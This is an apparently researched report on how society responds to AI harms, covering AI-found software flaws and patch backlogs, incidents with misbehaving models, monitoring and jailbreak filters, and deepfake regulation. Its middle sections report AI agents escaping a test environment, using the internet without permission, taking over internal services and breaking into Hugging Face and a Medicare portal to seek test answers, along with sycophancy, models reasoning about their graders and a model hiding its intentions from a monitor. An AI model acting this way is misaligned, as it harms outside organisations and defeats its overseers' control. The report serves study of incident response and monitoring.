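In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The ten thousand serious flaws mentioned earlier were in these partners' own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

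Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
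| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patches installed by most users | Unknown | Unknown |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12% but is still low. In May Anthropic said there were few patches partly because most of the 90-day window remained. By November that reason no longer applied to the first 1,596 flaws, which Anthropic had reported more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, maintainers had patched only about 39% of it.

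Maintainers patched 532 more flaws in the 164 days between the two counts, or just over three a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some will decide a flaw isn't worth fixing. Also, 3,225 of the reports went out without independent checks and may include false alarms.

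Outsiders have found it hard to check these numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, pointed out that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories when its public ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws. Anthropic has since published details of many more. It has also corrected its own count because many of the flaws it had reported turned out to be duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

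OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) described access to it as tightly controlled. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) says that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed in software its tools had scanned, and that an automatic check had counted over 500,000 more fixes. These totals are hard to compare with Anthropic's because a finding may be much less serious than a vulnerability, and because OpenAI doesn't say how often the automatic check is wrong.

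Daybreak also includes Patch the Planet, in which Trail of Bits tested the C library. Its engineers confirm the flaws themselves and send maintainers patches along with the reports. Maintainers accepted 37 patches in the first week. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives an undated count of 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and 472 accepted patches. That is 23% of the issues, about twice Anthropic's share. The two projects chose different software and count different things, so this is only weak evidence that sending a patch with the report speeds up the repair.

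### Where the delay moved

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that the delay is now in patching flaws rather than finding them. Both companies have a commercial interest in this claim because they sell AI tools for patching, but their figures mostly support it, while also showing that there is more than one backlog.

Possible flaws must first be confirmed as real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws Anthropic had found, and the company says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. About 94% of the reviewed flaws were real, so most of the unreviewed ones probably are too.

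Once a vulnerability is reported, it waits for the software's maintainers to fix it. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed time to write patches. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs forced the data-transfer tool cURL and an internet-wide programme run by HackerOne to stop paying rewards for bug reports.

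Writing patches also still takes time. In Trail of Bits' count, 1,376 of the 2,055 issues still had no patch, while maintainers had already accepted 70% of the patches that had been written. So even with OpenAI's models and paid experts, the largest backlog was in writing patches. An AI system can produce a patch in minutes, but maintainers want one that fixes the cause and doesn't break anything else.

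Flaws are fixed faster when the people who find them also own the code. Anthropic reports that its business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It says this was faster than patching open-source software mainly because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and careful private disclosure.

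Neither company has published how many users installed the patches. The evidence that installation is slow comes from Verizon's data and older cases such as Log4Shell. Owners will probably be slow to install patches for flaws found by AI too, and may become slower as they receive more of them. But the delay will vary. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so Mozilla's 271 fixes probably reached people quickly. A water company that has to shut down equipment to update it may wait months.

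Developers can avoid all these queues by using faster discovery to check new code before they release it. The flaws they find then never reach users, and nobody has to install a fix. Many of Anthropic's partners now check their code this way, but it doesn't help with software that people are already running.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

Some research tries to stop programmers from creating certain flaws. In C and C++, the programmer has to keep track of which parts of memory a program may use. A mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data that should be out of reach. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Java relies partly on checks made while the program runs, and Rust mostly on checks that must pass before the program can be built.

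Microsoft found that about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in its products came from memory mistakes, and Google found about the same share in Chrome. The flaws that AI finds look similar. In November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 entries from CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 65 of them involved reading or writing outside the permitted memory or using memory that the program had already released. That share may be inflated, because tools can confirm memory mistakes more easily than faults in a program's logic.

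Google has the best long-run evidence. Around 2019 it began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, and in 2021 it added support for Rust. Memory mistakes caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google improved its testing in those years too, so memory-safe languages may not explain the whole decline.

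Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, and Google estimates that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline happens at a constant rate, the number of flaws in existing code halves every 1.7 to 2.8 years. A developer who stops adding new flaws can expect a large fall within a few years. Android's drop from 223 to 85 is a halving about every 2.2 years, which is within that range, although Google was still adding some C and C++ code.

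All this took almost two decades. Rust began as one programmer's project in 2006 and had its first stable release in 2015. Android adopted it six years later, and memory mistakes took another four years to fall below 20%. AI might shorten the next transition by translating old programs. Anthropic mentions this as a use for its model but gives no results.

Memory-safe languages also fail to prevent many flaws. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, which was written in Java, a memory-safe language. Programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections when they need to, and one of the 65 memory flaws on Anthropic's list is in Firecracker, a program that Amazon wrote in Rust.

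Formal verification can rule out more. Researchers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code does it. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its roughly 8,700 lines of C took about 11 person-years, plus nine more for reusable methods and tools. At the same rate, a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work by writing the proofs, which a computer can check no matter who or what wrote them. People would still have to describe the correct behaviour, and software proven to match a wrong description could still be vulnerable.

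A tool that speeds up patching saves some time on each flaw, while a safer language prevents some flaws entirely, so nobody has to find them, fix them or install updates for them. Over a decade or two, research on safer languages and proofs therefore looks more worthwhile than research on faster patching. It would be nearly useless if started after an attack, so people have to do it in advance if they do it at all.

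### Whether defensive research helps attackers

A tool that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-5.5-Cyber, the company's model for approved defenders, scored 39.5% on a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Some of the difference may come from fewer refusals, since OpenAI also made the model more permissive.

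Whether this is a reason to hold back depends partly on what abilities attackers would gain anyway. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, holding back defensive work would delay attackers only briefly, and defenders would lose their chance to prepare. The objection is stronger when defensive research produces an ability that attackers would otherwise have lacked for years.

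Developers also reply that they can give defenders access first, which has clearly worked for some defenders, including Mozilla. But a head start helps only to the extent that people can repair flaws and install the fixes before it ends. Anthropic's project had run for about seven months by the November count. If attackers had gained a similar model that day, they could have looked for the more than 4,400 reported flaws that still had no known patch, as well as thousands that Anthropic hadn't yet reported. Early access would have helped more if reviewers, maintainers and update systems had been ready before the model was.

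Most defenders don't have early access. Anthropic's programme covered about 200 organisations after its June expansion, and the company says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best tools. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, partly to reach groups such as local governments and open-source maintainers. Wider access helps more defenders but gives attackers more chances to steal an account or pass as a legitimate customer.

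Restricted access also depends on developers controlling their own models. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Nobody can restrict an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The objection applies much less to other kinds of defensive research. Memory-safe languages, proofs that a program works correctly, and more reliable ways to deliver updates give attackers almost nothing to use.

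## Correcting AI models that misbehave

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can give every user a new version by replacing the model, without waiting for millions of owners to install a patch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the company did this in about a day in April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In July 2026, however, OpenAI didn't find out that its own AI agents had attacked another company until 11 days after the attack began and a week after it ended. It then needed several weeks of repairs and tests before it restarted its largest training run.

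### The possible responses

The quickest complete remedy is usually to withdraw the model and go back to an earlier version. The developer has already tested that version, and doesn't need to design a fix or know why the new one misbehaves. It does need a stored copy of the earlier version, enough servers to run it, and users who can manage without whatever the new version added.

A developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This takes hours, but the model may not follow the instructions reliably. Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that check what people ask and what the model answers. A developer can update them without changing the main model, so updates are fast once somebody has examples of what to block. Restricting access is also fast if the developer already knows who its customers are. OpenAI's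 *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company at first let only a small group of testers use Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, for advanced security work.

Halting training can take minutes if somebody on duty has the authority to stop an expensive run. It keeps misbehaviour from getting worse or spreading to later models, but does not change the versions people are already using. Retraining is slower because the developer has to find the cause of the behaviour, change it, train the model again and repeat the tests.

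None of these responses affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because filters and account checks run on the developer's servers. People can also train a copy further to remove its refusals.

Open-weight models need protection in place before release. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Research like this can reduce the need to respond to harms from an open-weight model, though it can't speed up the response.

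### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched feedback for two days and could see the problem by Sunday. They changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

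The response took about five days, three of them for detection. By 2 May OpenAI suspected that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause the problem. The company had restored the old version about three days earlier, so finding the cause didn't delay the response.

OpenAI could have detected the problem before the release. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery, although Perez, Ringer and colleagues had published some sycophancy tests in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). OpenAI also had its own researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. None of this research saved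 time, because OpenAI hadn't made it part of its launch checks. The company said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. The models were working as agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

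| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| 5 to 7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuild it and restart the tests |
| 9 July | The agents begin their actions against Hugging Face |
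| 11 July | They run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and its close relatives |
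| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |

The attack lasted about four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the last action to the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access. OpenAI's decisive alert came almost six days later, so Hugging Face had stopped the attack before the agents' developer knew about it.

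Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to find the attack by sorting security alerts, and then to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. It recommends that defenders choose and check such a model before an incident, which takes little work.

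Identifying the source of the attack took longer. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later OpenAI had its own alert, and its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI made the connection only about a day after it began looking at its agents.

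The larger delay came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and investigators traced it to the right test. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The existing detector had worked, so a better one would not have helped much that day.

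Even on 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but it had trouble finding every copy even on its own computers, and four days later it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

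### Whether earlier safety research saved time

The earlier research most relevant to this attack is on monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second AI model can read it for signs of cheating or sabotage. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to check a model's actions even if its training had failed, such as having a weaker model, GPT-3.5, look for faults that the stronger GPT-4 had deliberately hidden in code.

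Before July, OpenAI already had monitors of this kind on most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not on the tests that the attack came from. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

If staff had acted on that alert, they could have prevented the breach. But the claim is about a later system, and OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. Staff also might not have stopped the agents, given what they did on 27 June. OpenAI doesn't trace its monitors to particular papers or estimate how many days the research saved. Its account supports, at most, the conclusion that earlier research could have sped up detection if the company had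 applied it more widely.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their review covered only 7 to 13 July. It left out the warnings in May and June and everything OpenAI did after its alert on 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate some findings, but it was advising OpenAI.

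OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, has access to tools during training or testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both targets are met, the activity is paused within about an hour of the system first noticing a problem, and staff don't have to prove that the model is dangerous before stopping it. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running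 the monitored models.

Monitors can fail in ways that are hard to notice. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Retraining can also make a monitor less useful. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating.

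### Pausing training and testing again

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and the developer rewards the results it wants. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, 39 days after it linked its agents to the attack. It spent this time isolating its test computers, limiting internet access, extending monitoring and running smaller experiments to see how its models behaved. Repair and renewed testing took much longer than notifying Hugging Face, which took hours, or the public, which took a day.

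OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, adding tempting targets that the models were supposed to leave alone. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to access those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model may behave well because it recognises the test, and the July agents had often reasoned about how OpenAI would grade them. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, but doesn't separate their effect from that of its work after July, so the comparison can't show how much time the earlier research saved.

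In September another research model gained limited internet access because of a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), dated the incident to 20 September. The Straits Times reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, once OpenAI had set teams of agents to attack its new defences and fixed the flaws they found. The summer's work may have made this second response faster, or the incident may simply have been smaller, and OpenAI hasn't said which.

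### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

An OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian website for Medicare statistics on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The agent was researching spending on medicines as part of an internal test. It read internal files and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

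Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails the Australian government released on 23 November. They show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Detection therefore took up to 55 days, and notification took at least another 29. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

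The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. According to Information Age, the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. Throughout this time, the flaw in the portal was presumably open to anyone else who found it. Better research might have shortened the 55 days, but once OpenAI had checked the facts, a phone call to a named official would have removed most of the delay that followed.

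OpenAI may have had a queue of incidents to report. Its review began after the Hugging Face attack, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It has a formal "Slow Track" for publishing incidents that affect outsiders. There can be good reason to delay publishing an incident, as with software flaws, but not to delay telling the owner of the affected system.

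Anthropic had a similar delay. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came between 91 and 120 days after the first breach. This total combines detection, investigation and notification, so it can't be compared stage by stage with OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier may have prompted Anthropic to look.

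| Incident | Until the developer noticed | From then until it told those affected | From then until it had stopped the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 days | Users could already see the behaviour | About 2 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 days, counting 1 for attribution | Same day | 5 days, apart from one overlooked version |
| Medicare | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | Unknown |
| Anthropic's tests | Part of 91 to 120 days | Part of 91 to 120 days | Unknown |

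In both the GPT-4o and Hugging Face cases, detecting the harm took longer than any other stage before the model stopped. Harm was easiest to notice when millions of people were talking to the model, and hardest when an agent was working alone on one of billions of runs. Automated monitoring is most valuable for agents working alone, because no company could have people read the records of so many runs.

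### Filters prepared before an attack

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model gives an answer it should refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could block new jailbreaks after seeing very few of them. The researchers took one example of each type and had a language model write many variations on it. They then trained a filter on the variations and tested it on jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

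The filter cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types as the examples by a factor of more than 240. For jailbreaks that differed more from the examples, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15. A 60% success rate would therefore fall to less than 0.25% in the first case and less than 4% in the second. The researchers also tested their defences on ordinary conversations, because a filter could stop every attack by refusing everything.

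This is good evidence that advance research can shorten the time it takes to design a countermeasure. A developer that already has the method can train a filter without first collecting thousands of real attacks. But the experiment started with an example of an attack, so it didn't measure how long a developer would take to notice the first one. The approach also lets some attacks succeed before the filter exists. Peng and colleagues recognised that this makes it better suited to harms such as spam, where a few early successes do limited damage, than to harms such as assistance with a weapon.

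Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are meant to block harmful requests before anyone has seen a successful attack. Anthropic writes a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. A language model uses the list to generate training examples, including many disguised requests. Anthropic then trains one filter to check what the user writes and another to check the answer as the main model produces it. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and train new filters without retraining the main model.

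| Version | Effect on attacks | False refusals | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test | 0.38 percentage points more refusals of real traffic | 23.7% |
| Successor, 2026 | Strong protection in over 1,700 hours of attempts by testers | 0.05% of real traffic | About 1% |

The figures for the first version come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of testing, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The defence made attacks much harder, but in a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past the filters at all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked on every level.

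Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computing power the filters need by screening in two steps. A light check covers every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger filter. The new filters also read each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which helps when an answer looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's monitoring also starts with light checks, but its 20% overhead isn't directly comparable because its investigators examine long sequences of actions for many kinds of misbehaviour.

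The average rate of false refusals can hide a serious problem for a small group. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, which most people would never notice. But other companies' filters blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff while they were investigating an attack, because an investigator's questions look much like an attacker's. Approving investigators in advance would avoid this delay. OpenAI (2026) says it brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the attack.

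These filters could not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI had left its filters off during the test to measure what the models could do.

### Plans for an emergency

Companies and governments could agree beforehand on what each will do when a model causes harm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. It proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

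The idea borrows from older systems. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a shared vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that people don't have to agree on terms during a crisis.

Companies have reasons not to do this voluntarily. A company pays for its own preparations, while much of the benefit goes to others. If it commits to acting on a particular sign, it loses the freedom to decide later, and a false alarm could be expensive. Mengesha would therefore reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Companies might also put up a bond that they would lose if they didn't act when their own conditions were met.

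He reports no trial of the registry, so the incidents of 2026 are the best way to judge it. In the Medicare case, a registered contact could have saved much of the nine days the news took to move through the Australian government, and a deadline could have shortened the 29 days before the email. Neither would have helped OpenAI discover the access. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies were already in contact on 17 July. If they had agreed to exchange stolen credentials and account names after any attack, they might have found the connection up to three days earlier. That would have been too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but early enough to keep the agents from reaching further into OpenAI's own systems.

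A list of scenarios can also miss the next emergency. The examples in Mengesha's March 2026 paper include people using agents for crime and a model copying itself out of its developer's control. They don't include a developer's own test agents attacking another company, which happened four months later. Parts of a plan would still apply, such as whom to call and who may stop a run.

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the attack but acknowledges that it needed clearer rules on when to escalate a warning, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. A registry would help only if the people on duty knew their role and had practised it. Australia is now reviewing whether its procedures can handle AI incidents. Tom's Hardware reports that the findings will inform new legislation, which Information Age expects in 2027.

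## Responding to AI-made fake images and fraud

A developer can replace a misbehaving model in a day, but it can't delete the images the model has already made, because copies are on other people's websites and phones. Researchers have been working on ways to mark images since the 1990s. The first widely noticed deepfakes, AI-made videos that put one person's face on another's body, appeared in late 2017. About nine years later, on 2 December 2026, the European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply.

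### Avoiding, defending against and remedying a harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe how an AI capability leads to damage in five steps. Someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Developers can intervene in the first two steps by changing the model or limiting who gets it. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the later steps adaptation. Of these, avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

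Suppose a schoolboy uses a website to make a fake nude picture of a classmate from her photo. If the initial harm is other people seeing the picture, avoidance includes making it a crime to create such pictures and removing the apps that make them from app stores. Defence includes a social network recognising the picture and blocking it before anyone sees it. Remedies include deleting copies and stopping the bullying at school. British and EU lawmakers now in effect count making the picture as the initial harm. Under that definition, blocking the upload is a remedy, and there is little left to do as defence.

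Labelling the picture as AI-made would help the girl little, since her classmates may know it is fake and pass it around anyway. Labels mainly protect people from being fooled, for instance by a forged video of an election candidate. For such a video, Bernardi and colleagues list origin records and detection tools as defences, criminal penalties as avoidance, and investigations or even rerunning the election as remedies.

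Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat three steps: assess the risk, choose a response, then carry it out and measure whether it works. The third step can fail even when experts agree on the first two, because too few people understand the response, institutions lack the capacity, or countries don't coordinate. Measures against smoking, for example, took decades after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that the particular measures they list would work.

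### Records, watermarks and detectors

A provenance record describes where an image came from. Under C2PA, the main standard, a camera or program attaches a list of who or what made the image and how it was edited, then signs the list with a cryptographic key. If anyone later changes the image or the list, the signature no longer matches.

Adobe founded a group to promote such records in 2019, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news media. The coalition that writes the standard formed in February 2021. According to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), camera makers first supported the system in 2022, and Google and Samsung phones followed in late 2024 and early 2025. After two weeks of testing, PetaPixel judged the system mostly useless because each company had adopted a different part of it. Samsung attached records only to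 pictures edited with AI, so other photos had no record to prove that they were ordinary photos.

C2PA (2026) says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, however, found records on only 15 of the 6,845 images it had sampled by 1 July 2026 (0.22%). That was up from 0.09% in May, though the May figure represents only four images with records. While records are this rare, a viewer can't infer anything from a missing one.

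Websites also remove provenance records that people have attached to files. *Durable Content Credentials How Provenance Survives Metadata Stripping*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, lists Facebook, Instagram, X and WhatsApp among the services that routinely delete all embedded data from uploaded pictures. According to the post, LinkedIn keeps and displays the record, though how services treat the data varies by file type. The Washington Post got a similar result in an independent test in October 2025, when it uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real.

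Watermarks are harder to strip because they are part of the image itself. Google DeepMind released its watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. One neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels, and a second, trained alongside it, recognises them. A version for text slightly changes how often the model picks certain words. By November 2025 Google said it had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content.

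SynthID is widely used in Google's own products, but it doesn't cover generators whose developers haven't adopted it. Users of open-weight models can usually turn watermarking off. In the original code for Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, they could do this by deleting one line. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that their removal tool, UnMarker, defeated SynthID on 79% of the images they tried, a figure that Google disputed. They tested a deliberate attack under laboratory conditions, so the result is little guide to how many watermarks survive ordinary sharing, and independent figures on that are scarce.

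Detectors look for signs of AI in images that carry neither a record nor a watermark. In a public contest whose results Facebook published in 2020, the best detector was right about 83% of the time on videos like those it had trained on, but only 65% on videos it had never seen. The problem has persisted. Open-source detectors scored 45 to 50% lower on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people had actually shared in 2024, than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. Platforms and newsrooms use detectors, but there seems to be no public count of how much material they check.

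Even a good detector is hard to use on everything people post. If 100 of 10,000 images are fake, a detector that is right 90% of the time on both fake and genuine images will flag 90 of the fakes but also 990 genuine images, so only about 8% of its warnings will be correct. A platform that deleted every flagged image would mostly delete genuine ones. Research that lowered the error rate would directly help by letting platforms act without a person checking each case.

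### From the first deepfakes to the Take It Down Act

American lawmakers knew about sexual deepfakes early. In February 2018, within about three months of the first press reports, Reddit banned the forum where they had first spread. That December a senator introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes, and in June 2019 a member of the House introduced one requiring watermarks. Congress passed neither bill. In September 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. The European Parliament was still using nearly the same figure, up to 95%, in 2026, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*.

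Some US states acted quickly, beginning with Virginia in 2019, but the president did not sign the federal Take It Down Act until 19 May 2025 (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). The act covers both real and AI-made intimate images. Its ban on publishing them applied at once, but platforms had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026). A platform that doesn't comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

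Finding the copies depends on older research. In 2009 Microsoft and a computer scientist at Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes the picture. Platforms had used such codes for years to find images of child abuse. Since December 2021 adults have been able to make a code for an intimate picture on their own device and send only the code to participating platforms. Without this technique, platforms would have found it much harder to meet a 48-hour deadline for every copy.

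The victim still has to find the first copy and report it. That can work for one picture posted by a former partner, but it works badly when an AI system makes thousands of pictures an hour, as happened four months before the platform duties began.

### The Grok images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real people, and many asked it to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Its researchers used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, then scaled the result up to the total of 4.6 million (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The estimate includes about 23,000 images of children, or only about 100 in the sample. A more cautious count by The New York Times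 (2026) found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

| Date | What happened | Days since the feature appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X offers users a feature for altering photos | 0 |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X | 7 |
| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users | 11 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 14 |
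| 14 January | xAI, Grok's developer, adds technical limits | 16 |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | 28 |
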